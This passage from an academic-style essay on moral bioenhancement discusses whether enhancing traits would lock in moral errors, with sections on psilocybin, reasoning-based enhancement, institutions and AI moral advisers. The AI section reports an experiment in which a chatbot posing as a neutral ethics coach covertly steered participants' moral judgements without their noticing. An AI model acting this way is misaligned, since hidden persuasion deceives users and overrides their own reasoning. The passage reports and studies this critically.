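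A defender can answer that drugs would strengthen only the motivation and leave beliefs open to argument. Persson and Savulescu argued in 2019 that moral attitudes are more open to cultural and cognitive influence than their critics Buchanan and Powell seem to think. Nobody can test whether enhanced attitudes would stay equally open until an enhancement exists, but if they did, later generations could redirect them as people now redirect what they learned at school.

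Fabiano adds that relying on tradition also changes human biology. He argues that culture has shaped human genes through the choice of sexual partners, and that this produced some past moral progress. He acknowledges that the evidence for such selection on genes for social behaviour is preliminary. Even if he is right, genetic change through mate choice takes many generations, which gives people far more time to notice a mistake than a drug programme would.

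### Moral regress and the wish to secure past gains

Defenders can also question whether revisability is always good, since a society that can change its moral views can change them for the worse. Persson and Savulescu suspect that official anti-racism often hides a hostility that breaks out again under certain conditions, such as scarcity of resources. They cite the violence in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s and call it naive to think that this cannot happen again.

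Mill also worried about regress. In 1857 a court in Cornwall sentenced a man to twenty-one months in prison for saying offensive words about Christianity and writing them on a gate. Mill warned that the state of public opinion was no guarantee against the return of worse forms of persecution.

A defender might ask why anyone should want to keep a return to slavery possible. Countries already make some moral gains hard to undo. In 1865, four years after Congress passed the Corwin Amendment to protect slavery, the United States adopted the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished it except as punishment for a crime. Few people would object that this made abolition harder for later majorities to reverse. If a constitution can acceptably make some moral changes harder to reverse, perhaps strengthening human dispositions can too.

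Fixing dispositions differs somewhat from amending a constitution, because a large enough majority can repeal an amendment, and an amendment leaves people able to see why they might want to. Fixing dispositions is also a good idea only when a society's morals are sound, and a government in moral decline would probably believe that its morals were sound.

Another difficulty comes from Mill, who thought that a true belief which nobody discusses becomes a "dead dogma", which people hold as a prejudice and may give up at the first superficial objection. A drug might stop them from giving it up, but it would not restore their understanding of it. For example, a woman with a fixed horror of slavery might picture chains and auctions, and so feel nothing when she hears of a brickworks that holds families for years to work off a debt. To recognise this as the same wrong, she has to know what made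 slavery wrong. A strong general aversion to cruelty would probably serve her better than a fixed rejection of slavery.

Even Persson and Savulescu do not regard all of present official morality as settled. They are much more certain that race and gender do not justify unequal treatment than that all human beings have an equal worth which no animal shares. They think it is still an open question whether the second doctrine is moral progress. A programme to secure past gains would have to separate these cases, and the people running it would be relying on their own confidence to do so.

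### How often a defender can afford to be wrong

A simple calculation shows what a defender has to establish. Suppose a programme would completely fix some disposition that society now approves. Let $p$ be the probability that the disposition is a moral error. If it is sound, let $r$ be the chance that society would lose it without the programme, and $G$ the harm of losing it. If it is an error, let $c$ be the chance that society would correct it without the programme, and $E$ the harm of being unable to. Leaving aside any effect on human survival, the programme does more good than harm on average only if

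$$(1-p)\,r\,G > p\,c\,E.$$

Suppose the defender is 95% sure that the disposition is sound, so $p$ is 5%, and that there is a 10% chance of losing a sound disposition and a 50% chance of correcting a mistaken one. If $G$ and $E$ are equal, the left side is 0.095 and the right side is 0.025, in units of $G$, so the programme is a good bet.

But $G$ and $E$ are probably not equal. A society that loses a sound disposition can regain it as long as nothing has been locked in, whereas an error that a programme locks in may last as long as the programme's effects. If a typical regress lasts three generations, a locked-in error lasts thirty, and each generation suffers equally, then $E$ is ten times $G$. With the same values for $r$ and $c$, the programme is then worth having only if $p$ is below about 2%, so the defender who was 95% sure is no longer sure enough.

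The value of $p$ depends on the error rate for dispositions of the kind the defender wants to strengthen, including the content and balance the treatment would give them. Williams's estimates do not determine it, because they concern how likely a society is to be badly wrong about *something*. General kindness seems to have a good record, though critics could point to cases where it went to the wrong people. Obedience to social superiors has a poor record. A defender therefore has to choose the right comparison class before she looks at history, since she could get almost any error rate by choosing it afterwards.

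She could also look for dispositions that make regress less likely without making correction less likely. The inequality assumes that a programme blocks both equally. Stronger general sympathy might prevent a return to cruel punishments and still help people notice victims they now overlook. If so, she could accept a much higher value of $p$.

Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh every other effect of a moral enhancement programme, because the value of humanity's whole future is at stake. For the same reason, any later increase in that risk caused by uncorrected moral errors could matter just as much. Anyone who defends a programme on these grounds therefore has to show that it would make humanity safer over the long run as well as in this century.

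## The case for enhancing reasoning and openness instead

Schaefer recommends indirect moral enhancement, which leaves people to form their own moral views. The enhancer would not need to know which of today's moral beliefs are mistaken, because people who reason better might find the mistakes themselves, including the enhancer's own. Schaefer expects some of them to adopt values the enhancer strongly disagrees with, and he considers this an advantage.

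The proposal limits how the enhancer can judge her own success. She can test whether a treatment has made people better at spotting contradictions, but to test whether it has made them morally better, she would have to use her own moral views as the standard. She would then start to favour treatments that make people agree with her. Schaefer accepts this limit as a drawback of the proposal.

He also makes the difference between direct and indirect enhancement depend partly on the enhancer's intentions. Intentions matter because they affect which treatments an enhancer selects, even though a drug has the same effects whatever the reason for giving it. Suppose a ministry tries out ten courses in reasoning. If it adopts the course whose graduates make the fewest logical errors, those graduates could reach any moral conclusion. If it adopts the course whose graduates become most altruistic, it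 is using a reasoning course to spread its own idea of altruism, which Schaefer classes as direct enhancement.

### What Schaefer would improve

Schaefer starts from John Harris's suggestion that better cognition can make people more moral by correcting their factual beliefs. Schaefer thinks this helps only with moral claims that depend on particular facts, so he adds four broader aims: better logic, better conceptual understanding, less cognitive bias and less weakness of will.

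Logic matters because the correct moral views, whatever they are, should be consistent with one another. Conceptual understanding matters because someone with only a vague idea of killing cannot work out what a ban on killing forbids. The biases he would reduce include confirmation bias (giving too much weight to evidence for one's existing opinion), conformity to other people's beliefs, and sensitivity to how a question is worded. Reducing the first two should directly increase revisability, since confirmation bias makes people overlook evidence against their views and conformity discourages them from voicing doubts.

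Weakness of will means acting against one's own better judgement, as when a woman believes she ought to give a large sum to charity but keeps the money. Schaefer would strengthen people's self-control in general, or let them alter the particular desires that get in their way. The second option allows direct moral enhancement, but only of oneself. The state would permit it and perhaps fund research, but would not press anyone to take part. People would keep their considered judgements, so those who disagree with prevailing moral views would continue to disagree.

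### Six capacities of a reliable judge

Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, extend this list. They want to make people such as jurors, officials and members of ethics committees more likely to reach correct moral conclusions, without first deciding what those conclusions are. Their model is a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls, who picked out "competent judges" of moral questions by their abilities and not by the principles they apply. Schaefer and Savulescu name six capacities:

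- logical competence, which includes noticing contradictions in one's own views
- conceptual understanding, or a clear grasp of what a moral idea means and where it applies
- empirical competence, which covers memory and knowledge of relevant facts
- openness to revision, or willingness to change a view after careful reflection
- empathetic understanding, or the ability to imagine what another person is going through
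- bias avoidance, or keeping irrelevant factors out of a moral judgement

The capacities work together. A voter might believe that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that he should go unpunished because he does so much good. Logical competence lets her see that these beliefs are inconsistent, but she also needs openness to give one up. Schaefer and Savulescu think a person who always refuses to change her mind cannot improve morally, however well she reasons. They admit that some conservatism may be justified, because someone who keeps changing her views becomes unreliable to others and may lose a stable sense of who she is.

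Empathy looks out of place on a list that is supposed to be neutral. Schaefer had earlier doubted that anyone could identify good emotional functioning without judging its moral results. He and Savulescu address this by separating empathy from sympathy. They want someone judging torture to understand what it is like, but they leave out the desire to relieve suffering because it already assumes a moral view. This keeps the list more neutral but makes the capacity less useful, since a skilled torturer may understand his victim's experience very well.

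### Huckleberry Finn and strength of will

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim wrongs Jim's owner, and he considers turning Jim in. When the moment comes, he cannot do it, and he sees this as weakness. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the episode in 1974 to show that weakness of will can lead to the right action. If a treatment had strengthened Huck's will, he would have sent Jim back to slavery.

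Schaefer replies that Huck's case is striking because it is unusual. When people fail to do what they think they should, they are more often being selfish, like the woman who keeps her money. He also argues that considered judgements deserve more trust than passing inclinations because they take more into account. An enhancement only has to make people better on the whole, so it can still succeed despite a few cases like Huck's.

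This is a reasonable answer if the question is whether stronger wills would improve everyday conduct. It is less convincing against the lock-in objection, which concerns errors that a whole society shares. Where nearly everyone's considered judgement supports the practice of slavery, the sympathy that makes some people break the rules may be one of the few things that could lead them to question slavery. Stronger wills would also help opponents of slavery, such as a farmer who thinks he should hide fugitives but fears his neighbours. In a slave society, though, far more people would become better at acting on the wrong conviction. Strengthening people's wills is therefore safest where they have already had a chance to examine their convictions.

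Huck's case is also a problem for enhancing reasoning. If he were more consistent, he might treat his friendship as a bias and conclude that he must return Jim. Schaefer and Savulescu answer that improving his other capacities would steer him away from that conclusion. Huck would learn that claims about racial inferiority are false, understand better what slavery would mean for Jim, and be readier to reject the morality he grew up with.

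Schaefer and Savulescu add that becoming consistent helps even if people are no better than chance at choosing which belief to drop, since it eliminates a set of beliefs that cannot all be true. But this gain is small. Suppose someone holds two contradictory beliefs, one true and one false, and drops one at random. The belief she keeps has a 50% chance of being true, so on average the proportion of her beliefs that are true has not changed. She may also have dropped the true belief, which could later have helped her correct the false one. The case for consistency depends on people usually dropping the false belief, which Schaefer and Savulescu think likely when all six capacities improve together.

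### Whether psilocybin makes people more open

Psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in magic mushrooms, once seemed able to increase openness. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011), in *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin*, reanalysed two trials with 52 volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen. They found that openness rose, and that it stayed above its original level for about a year in those who had a mystical experience during a session. This was surprising because core personality traits usually change little after the age of thirty.

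The evidence had weaknesses from the start. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* notes that the increase in openness appeared when the researchers pooled the two trials, which had used different dosing schedules, and that the original trial had found no significant effect. The volunteers in an early trial by Griffiths's group were also unusual. According to *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, 56% of them took part in religious or spiritual activities every day, and the staff had told the volunteers beforehand that psilocybin could increase their awareness and insight.

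A larger trial with a placebo group did not reproduce the result. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 89 healthy adults, of whom 30 had received 10 mg of psilocybin, 30 had received 25 mg and 29 a placebo. After 85 days, the change in openness was 0.43 points higher in the 25 mg group than in the placebo group (95% confidence interval −1.28 to 2.13). The average starting score was 34.4, so even the top of that interval would be a modest increase. About 37% of the participants had taken psilocybin before, which may have weakened the effect.

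The same participants took a test of cognitive flexibility, in which they had to notice that a rule had changed and learn the new one. Eight days after the dose, the three groups made about the same number of errors. The result doesn't support the idea that psilocybin makes people better at changing their minds, though learning a new rule is quite different from revising a moral view, and nobody took the test before the dose.

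Participants who took psilocybin reported that their values had changed. After 85 days, those on the higher dose reported a larger increase in concern for others than the placebo group, by half a point on a scale from −2 to +2. However, Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues think most participants could tell whether they had received psilocybin, and the questionnaire asked participants to judge in hindsight how much they had changed. Participants also completed questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility before and after the dose, and these showed no difference between the groups.

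Openness can also rise without a psychedelic. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023) compared psilocybin with a common antidepressant in people with depression. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* reports estimated increases in openness after six weeks of 0.23 with psilocybin and 0.28 with the antidepressant. Recovery from depression, or the attention patients received, could explain both increases.

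Outside the clinic, *Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany* (2026) compared students who tried a psychedelic for the first time with students who never did. The users' openness rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation more than the non-users', but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for background factors and multiple tests. PsyPost's *Classic psychedelics linked to lasting increases in openness and drops in neuroticism* describes a more favourable review of the field, though that review also found mixed results in controlled trials of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew.

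Even a reliable increase in this trait might not produce the openness that Schaefer and Savulescu want. Personality questionnaires count imagination and a taste for new experiences as openness, but a person can love experimental music and foreign travel and never reconsider a moral opinion. Psychedelics may also make people more suggestible. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) mentions calls for research on whether unscrupulous therapists or charismatic leaders could exploit this. Suggestibility would make people change their views more easily without helping them tell good reasons from bad ones.

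### AI moral advisers

Software could help people reason without altering their brains. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a program that would gather the facts relevant to a decision and apply the user's own moral standards to them. It would correct for human failings such as haste, ignorance and inconsistency. But a program that applies a user's standards also applies her moral errors, and could lead her to act on them more consistently.

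Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) proposed a Socratic assistant that would question users about their reasons. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) develops this idea under the name SocrAI, drawing partly on Schaefer and Savulescu's capacities. SocrAI would stay neutral about which values are right and commit only to minimal standards of open and rational discussion. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that current language models cannot reason morally because they cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. This is a greater problem for an adviser that gives verdicts than for one that only asks questions, since a good question can help even if the asker cannot reason morally.

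Recent experiments show how well chatbots can persuade people, which is different from helping them reason. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these experiments. In one, published in 2025, the language model GPT-4 persuaded people on political issues better than human debaters did when it had personal information about them. In the other, published in 2026, biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had warned them about the bias.

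Teng and colleagues then tested moral judgements. Their final sample was 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight mildly objectionable acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a teacher hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, while for the other four it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all the acts once more about two weeks later.

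The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of the participants who returned, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed did not change significantly.

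These results need some caution because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues found no such drift over the five-minute conversations. By the two-week follow-up, however, high ratings of the undiscussed acts had also fallen, so the evidence for an immediate effect is better than the evidence for a lasting one. Five minutes of careful thought about an act might itself make people's judgements more moderate, and comparison with a conversation about cats and dogs cannot rule this out. The paper's title is too strong too, since participants became somewhat more or less severe about minor wrongs but did not consistently change how much punishment they wanted.

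The chatbot's method is still a problem for the idea of a neutral Socratic adviser. Its instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach that should ask participants for their reasons, offer comparisons and end each turn with a question, without revealing which way it was pushing. It brought up foreseeable harm and the duties of a person's role to make people stricter, and motives and the pressure of circumstances to make them more lenient. All of these can be good moral considerations, so it could steer people without saying anything false or irrelevant. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the chatbot that discussed neutral topics. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, although similar ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

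Making people more open might increase this effect, since openness means being more willing to act on reasons that seem good. The experiment does not settle this, because participants completed a short personality questionnaire with two items on openness, but Teng and colleagues do not report whether the more open ones changed their ratings more. If they did, enhancing openness would help people who hear a variety of arguments and could harm those who get most of theirs from one source, especially if a whole population relied on the same chatbot.

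### Whether a procedure can be morally neutral

Critics can object that choosing a way of reasoning is already a moral choice. Bias is the clearest example. Schaefer and Savulescu define it as letting irrelevant factors influence a moral judgement, but somebody has to decide which factors are irrelevant. They admit that people disagree about whether favouring one's fellow citizens is a bias or a legitimate priority.

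They say that some standards are uncontroversial, such as the rule that people should not favour their relatives in public life. But when Teng and colleagues asked 42 people to rate the manager who promotes his badly performing relative, the average was 4.90 on the nine-point scale, and the answers varied widely. Many of them evidently did not consider such favouritism a serious wrong.

Schaefer and Savulescu also offer a more neutral definition, on which a person is biased only if she is influenced by factors that she herself considers irrelevant. A committed racist who thinks race is morally relevant would count as unbiased under this definition. They reply that such people are now fairly rare, and that most racism today comes from people who fail to live up to their own standards. That may be true, but committed racists were common in slave societies. The neutral definition therefore works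 worst when a whole society shares the error. The other definition relies on the enhancer's own view of what is relevant.

Openness is not neutral either. A believer who thinks moral truth comes from obedience to scripture may regard a readiness to revise moral views as a vice. Schaefer accepts that some religious traditions would reject parts of his programme. He answers that he recommends these procedures only as reliable ways of finding out what is valuable, not as valuable in themselves. He compares teaching them to teaching facts about history or science. The believer could reply that she disputes their reliability.

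So indirect enhancement does carry some moral content. It still has an advantage over direct enhancement, because a mistaken procedure usually leaves people better able to discover the mistake. Someone with better logic and more openness can use both to question her teacher's definition of bias, whereas stronger disgust would not help her question that disgust.

### Reasoning that defends old verdicts

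Better reasoning might also make people better at defending what they already believe. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people often reach a moral verdict by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If so, greater intelligence could just help them find better arguments for the same verdict. An educated slaveholder, for example, could write a more sophisticated defence of slavery than an uneducated one, and might find his own arguments reassuring.

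The objection is strong against a programme that improves only logic and verbal skill. Schaefer and Savulescu can answer that their programme also reduces confirmation bias and increases openness, which should make people less inclined to use their reasoning to rationalise. They point out that people already criticise one another for hypocrisy, which is a kind of inconsistency, and that many disputes about racism and sexism are about how common and harmful these are. Better knowledge and empathy could help with such disputes. But Schaefer and Savulescu offer no evidence that a treatment could improve all six capacities together. If logic proves much easier to enhance than openness, people could become better at rationalising before they become more willing to change.

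### Openness to bad arguments

An open person can give up a true belief as well as a false one. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that in each decade a fraction $a$ of the people who are wrong about some moral question come to the right view, and a fraction $b$ of those who are right come to the wrong one. In the long run, the share of people who are right approaches

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

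If $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 10%, this share is two thirds. Now suppose an enhancement doubles people's readiness to change their minds, whatever the quality of the argument, so that $a$ becomes 40% and $b$ becomes 20%. The long-run share is still two thirds, but society approaches it faster, whether by improving or by getting worse. If only 30% of people were right at the start, 52% are right after one decade, compared with 41% without the enhancement. If 90% were right at the start, the share falls to 76%, compared with 83% without it.

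If an enhancement helped people resist bad arguments, so that $b$ fell from 10% to 5% while $a$ stayed at 20%, the long-run share would rise to 80%. The model leaves out a great deal, including how people influence one another, but it suggests that openness is valuable mainly when people can also tell good arguments from bad. This favours Schaefer and Savulescu's full list over a drug that increases openness alone. Critics who oppose any increase in openness still have to explain why the present level is right.

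### Better judgement without better motives

Persson and Savulescu's main worry about relying on reasoning is that people often fail to do what they know is right. Reducing weakness of will would help people who sincerely want to act on their moral judgements, but it would not change the behaviour of a man who has thought carefully about global poverty, agrees that he could save lives, and has decided to put his own comfort first. Openness, as Schaefer and Savulescu describe it, is a willingness to revise beliefs, so it would not motivate him to act on them either.

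*Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017) proposes combining cognitive enhancement with a reduction in self-interest. On this proposal, people would not need stronger moral feelings, because self-interest would interfere less with the ones they already have. This might motivate the man who prefers his own comfort, but it brings back some of the risk of direct enhancement. Someone has to decide how much self-interest is too much, and people's present moral feelings would gain influence. In a society that admires self-sacrifice for the nation, less selfish citizens might make more willing soldiers in an unjust war.

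The lack of motivation is a serious defect if the enhancement is meant to prevent catastrophe soon, and Schaefer concedes that indirect enhancement may not produce the dramatic improvement that Persson and Savulescu hope for. The lack of motivation matters less if the aim is to find moral errors, because a few dissenters may be enough to start a correction. Whether their arguments change anything may depend more on courts, newspapers and legislatures than on anyone's traits.

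## The case that moral progress depends on institutions more than on traits

People have taught morality for at least 2,500 years, yet most of the moral progress that Buchanan and Powell describe in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) took place in the last 250. They attribute this to changes in the conditions people live in. Courts, markets, public health and democratic government gave more people the security in which sound moral reasoning can spread and influence what a society does.

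Buchanan and Powell's main opponents are Persson and Savulescu, whom they call "evoliberals". Buchanan and Powell think that evoliberals and "evoconservatives" both assume that evolution gave people narrow sympathies which culture can hardly widen. Evoconservatives conclude that moral ideals should be less ambitious, while evoliberals conclude that people should alter human nature. Buchanan and Powell reject the assumption, and Persson and Savulescu deny that they hold it in so strong a form.

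### How threats make people exclude outsiders

Some species of water flea have evolved to grow protective armour only if they develop where predators are likely. Buchanan and Powell call such traits adaptively plastic and argue that hostility to outsiders is one of them. If they are right, people will not necessarily develop this hostility in every environment, even though it evolved.

For early humans, strangers could be dangerous because they might attack, compete for food or carry unfamiliar diseases. But treating every stranger as an enemy ruled out trade, alliances and finding mates in other groups. A tendency to become hostile only where outsiders were likely to be a threat would have served people better than constant hostility. Buchanan and Powell therefore think that this hostility develops as people grow up, in response to cues that once went with such threats, including signs of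 infectious disease, shortages, and what their culture teaches them about outsiders.

People tend to distrust outsiders and deny them equal moral standing where these cues are strong. This response stays weak where the cues are weak, and people then have more room to use what Buchanan and Powell call "open-ended normativity", the capacity to reflect on moral norms and revise them.

Institutions can control many of the cues. Police and courts reduce violence, markets reward cooperation with strangers, and sanitation and vaccination reduce disease. People who grow up in safer conditions are then more likely to support inclusive institutions, which keep conditions safe for their children. But Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good and expect it to erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. Propaganda that portrays a minority as carriers of disease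 could therefore make people more hostile even without an epidemic.

The evidence for the model is uneven. Buchanan and Powell cite experiments in which signs of disease increased xenophobia, but say the details of this response remain unclear. They also point out that developed democracies almost never fight one another, though researchers disagree about why. The timing of moral progress fits the model, but literacy, wealth and religious life changed greatly over the same 250 years, so the timing alone cannot show that security was responsible.

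Persson and Savulescu accept that safer conditions reduce hostility but argue that moral inclusion requires more. A merchant who no longer fears foreigners may trade with them and still not care about a foreign beggar, who has nothing to sell. Buchanan and Powell think self-interest governed prehistoric attitudes to outsiders, so removing the threat might produce only a self-interested peace. Buchanan and Powell agree that safety does not automatically lead to deeper moral concern, and they rely on open-ended normativity, the capacity to reflect on and revise moral norms, to explain how people develop it. Persson and Savulescu don't see why reflection would take people any further.

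Britain's abolition of the slave trade, and later of slavery in its empire, is a good counterexample to the idea that only self-interest spreads. Abolition cost Britain a great deal and mainly benefited people who could offer it little in return. This supports Buchanan and Powell's claim that culture can extend moral concern, but does not show that greater security was the cause.

### Why drugs would leave the main obstacles in place

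Buchanan and Powell think people already have plenty of empathy but direct it mostly at their own group and at individuals they can picture. More empathy could make conflicts between groups worse, as some findings on oxytocin suggest. If altruism and hostility to outsiders have the same biological causes, a drug might not be able to strengthen one without the other. Persson and Savulescu reply that altruism can persist without conflict, even if it needed conflict to evolve. They add that a drug could target the hostile response directly, so that people would need more provocation to become hostile. Buchanan and Powell accept that such a drug is possible in theory but doubt it would be free of serious side effects.

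Some obstacles to moral progress come from false beliefs rather than poor motivation. Buchanan and Powell attribute much of the American opposition to climate policy to false beliefs about the evidence, which people hold partly because their community distrusts scientists. They do not find it credible that a drug or a genetic change could alter such patterns of belief and trust. Persson and Savulescu can answer that people would still favour their relatives and the near future even if nobody felt threatened and everyone knew the facts. Buchanan and Powell reply that institutions can curb these biases too. For example, many organisations have rules against nepotism, and the law of damages gives companies a reason to consider the later effects of their actions.

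Buchanan and Powell also ask how a mass programme could come about. To prevent genocide or nuclear terrorism, a treatment would have to reach people in democracies, dictatorships and theocracies, and even members of terrorist groups. Governments would quickly have to agree on the treatment, overcome religious objections and stop people from avoiding it. This would take an enormous cultural change, so Buchanan and Powell conclude that evoliberals cannot consistently claim that culture is too weak to solve these problems while relying on it to deliver the treatment.

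Persson and Savulescu answer that people who are too weak to do the right thing at the time can still be strong enough to prepare for it. A woman who knows she will fly whenever it is convenient might take a drug in a calmer moment to help her refuse later. This removes the contradiction only for people who already want to behave better, and it doesn't explain how the treatment would reach a terrorist who is content with his motives. Persson and Savulescu admit they have no satisfactory solution to the "boot-strapping problem", which is that morally imperfect people would have to develop the treatment and use it properly. They say the most likely outcome may be some disaster.

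They also point out that institutions face a similar problem. A law that made rich citizens pay more to fight climate change or global poverty would probably change their behaviour, but voters who care little about distant people are unlikely to support it. That is a fair point about laws that nobody has passed yet, but courts, contracts and criminal law have already changed behaviour on a large scale, and no biomedical treatment has. Buchanan and Powell do not object in principle to biomedical means, but conclude that these are "unlikely to play a necessary or even major role" in moral progress.

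### Whether a morally enhanced Aristotle would have condemned slavery

Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow reasoning but could not plan their own lives, so it was right and useful for a master to direct them. Pleasants (2018), in *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery ...?*, uses his example to question whether improving individuals is a good way to address wrongs that are part of how a society works.

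Suppose a treatment had strengthened Aristotle's altruism and sense of justice, the two dispositions that Persson and Savulescu favour. Greater altruism might have led him to urge masters to be kinder. A stronger sense of justice would have made him more anxious to give everyone their due, but he believed that a natural slave was due a master. Neither change would have corrected his view of what slaves were like, and he would still have lived in a society that depended on slave labour.

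For thousands of years, most people accepted slavery as natural and inevitable. Moral criticism became widespread only in the late eighteenth century, and within about a hundred years governments had abolished most of the slavery it targeted. Pleasants quotes the historian Thomas Haskell, who wrote that before the eighteenth century practically nobody, however compassionate or scrupulous, regarded slavery as an intolerable evil. Pleasants agrees with Haskell and others that people in earlier societies had about the same moral capacities as people today. If so, abolition must be explained by changes in society rather than by better moral capacities.

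He also argues that people who denounce racism today do not have a better moral psychology than their openly racist predecessors, and he cites studies that find unconscious bias in people who sincerely reject racism. This evidence is weaker than the historical evidence because researchers disagree about how well tests of unconscious bias predict behaviour.

Pleasants also discusses driving, an example he takes from the philosopher Douglas Husak. There are strong reasons at least to ask whether driving is morally wrong, but hardly anyone has asked. Pleasants does not claim that it is wrong. The example suggests that kind and thoughtful people can fail to question an everyday practice. A drug that made drivers more compassionate might make them slow down near schools without leading them to ask whether they should drive.

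A historian of abolition interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* gives more credit to ideas. The historian, who was once more sceptical of this view, thinks that new ways of looking at the world in the eighteenth century deepened an existing dislike of slavery. The interview also describes how campaigners against the slave trade drew attention to what everybody knew but preferred not to think about. Such a campaign can succeed only if people respond when they are made to think about it.

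Pleasants could accept all of this. Abolition may have needed people capable of sympathy, even if their sympathy does not explain why it happened when it did. Similarly, every house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen does not explain why one house burned down and its neighbour did not.

### Analysis: what the institutional view implies for lock-in

Suppose everyone in Europe had taken a treatment in 1700 that kept their sympathy, fairness and aggression at existing levels, and their descendants had inherited the effect. If moral capacities have stayed about the same since then, the treatment would have changed very little, and the campaign against slavery could still have succeeded. This is a serious problem for the claim that people's moral views cannot change if their dispositions don't.

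But an enhancement would change traits, and it might push some of them well beyond their historical range, so the past would be a poor guide to the result. It could also make attitudes less responsive to conditions, and Buchanan and Powell's model depends on that responsiveness. If the treatment of 1700 had fixed distrust of foreigners at the level typical of a country at war, a century of peace and better public health would have done much less to reduce it. Whether attitudes can still change with circumstances may therefore matter more than the level at which a treatment fixes a trait.

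The institutional view also weakens the case for enhancement. If traits have little effect on moral progress, strengthening them will achieve little, which leaves less reason to accept any risk. A critic who uses this argument against enhancement and also claims that traits could stop progress has to explain how they could block it without doing much to drive it.

One explanation is that institutions may need a few people who are willing to question norms but gain little from having more of them. Suppose a town council has 40 members and will debate an injustice only if at least one of them raises it. If each member independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of a debate is

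$$1-0.9^{40}\approx 98.5\%.$$

An enhancement that doubled each member's chance of raising the injustice to 20% would make a debate almost certain, a gain of only 1.5 percentage points. One that made members more deferential and cut each member's chance to 1% would reduce the chance of a debate to 33%, even with the council's rules unchanged. Real councillors influence one another, and raising an injustice is only the first step in correcting it. Still, the example shows how traits could do more to block progress than to cause it. Free expression, which Buchanan and Powell consider a safeguard against exclusionary beliefs, is of little use if nobody wants to say anything unpopular.

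A mass programme could also damage the institutions. If it needed as much enforcement as Buchanan and Powell expect, some authority would have the power to override personal and religious objections in many countries. That authority could suppress criticism of its moral views whether or not the drug worked.

### Fabiano's case for pursuing both

*Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?* (Fabiano 2020) argues that societies should pursue enhancement and institutional reform together. Fabiano accepts that human morality is flexible but points out that a flexible trait can still be hard to change culturally. Peaceful conditions in prehistory may have favoured enough respect for outsiders to make trade possible, but he doubts that they favoured anything like the global cooperation needed to control nuclear weapons or climate change.

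He also questions the evidence for traditional progress. Some research suggests that wars have become less frequent because countries are now further apart on average, and that their readiness to fight has increased. Other work suggests that wars may have become rarer but deadlier, in which case we can learn little from a few peaceful decades. And even if democracy makes most countries more peaceful, a single rogue state with catastrophic weapons could cause disaster.

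Fabiano's other argument is about money and lives. Abolishing slavery in the United States took a civil war. He thinks a technology that helped supporters of slavery see enslaved people as their equals might have prevented that war. He adds that the Iraq War, a recent attempt to spread democracy, cost more than a trillion dollars and killed hundreds of thousands of people. He finds it hard to imagine that using moral enhancement to reduce aggression in one rogue nation would cost more or kill more people.

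This comparison is unfair to institutions. Fabiano compares the actual cost of an invasion with the imagined cost of a treatment that does not exist, and he leaves others to assess whether enhancement is safe and effective. Buchanan and Powell recommend courts, markets and disease control, which usually do not require an invasion. A rogue government would also have good reason to refuse a drug that made its soldiers less aggressive, so other countries might have to go to war to impose it.

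Fabiano's more modest conclusion is reasonable. Nobody knows whether institutional reform will be enough, and Buchanan and Powell admit that it may come too late to prevent a catastrophe. These are good reasons to study both approaches, but they do not settle how much money and attention each should get, which is what Buchanan and Powell mainly dispute.

In his Civil War example, abolitionists did not govern the slave states, so they could not have decided who received a moral enhancement there. Legislators and doctors who supported slavery would have had far more influence, and many of them saw opposition to slavery as the problem. In 1851 the Southern physician Samuel Cartwright described the urge to escape from slavery as a disease, which he called drapetomania.

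## What past character-reform programmes would have made permanent

Samuel Cartwright had no drug for drapetomania, the disease he claimed made enslaved people want to escape, so he recommended whipping. If he had had a treatment that permanently removed the wish to escape, slaveholders would have paid for it, and many of their neighbours would have thought it improved people's characters. Other attempts to reform character raise the same worry. For each, one can ask which trait the reformers wanted to change, who supported them, how people judge that aim now, and what a lifelong or heritable treatment would have made permanent. This test is narrower than Williams's inductive argument, which draws on past moral errors of every kind.

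### Sterilisation in the Nordic welfare states

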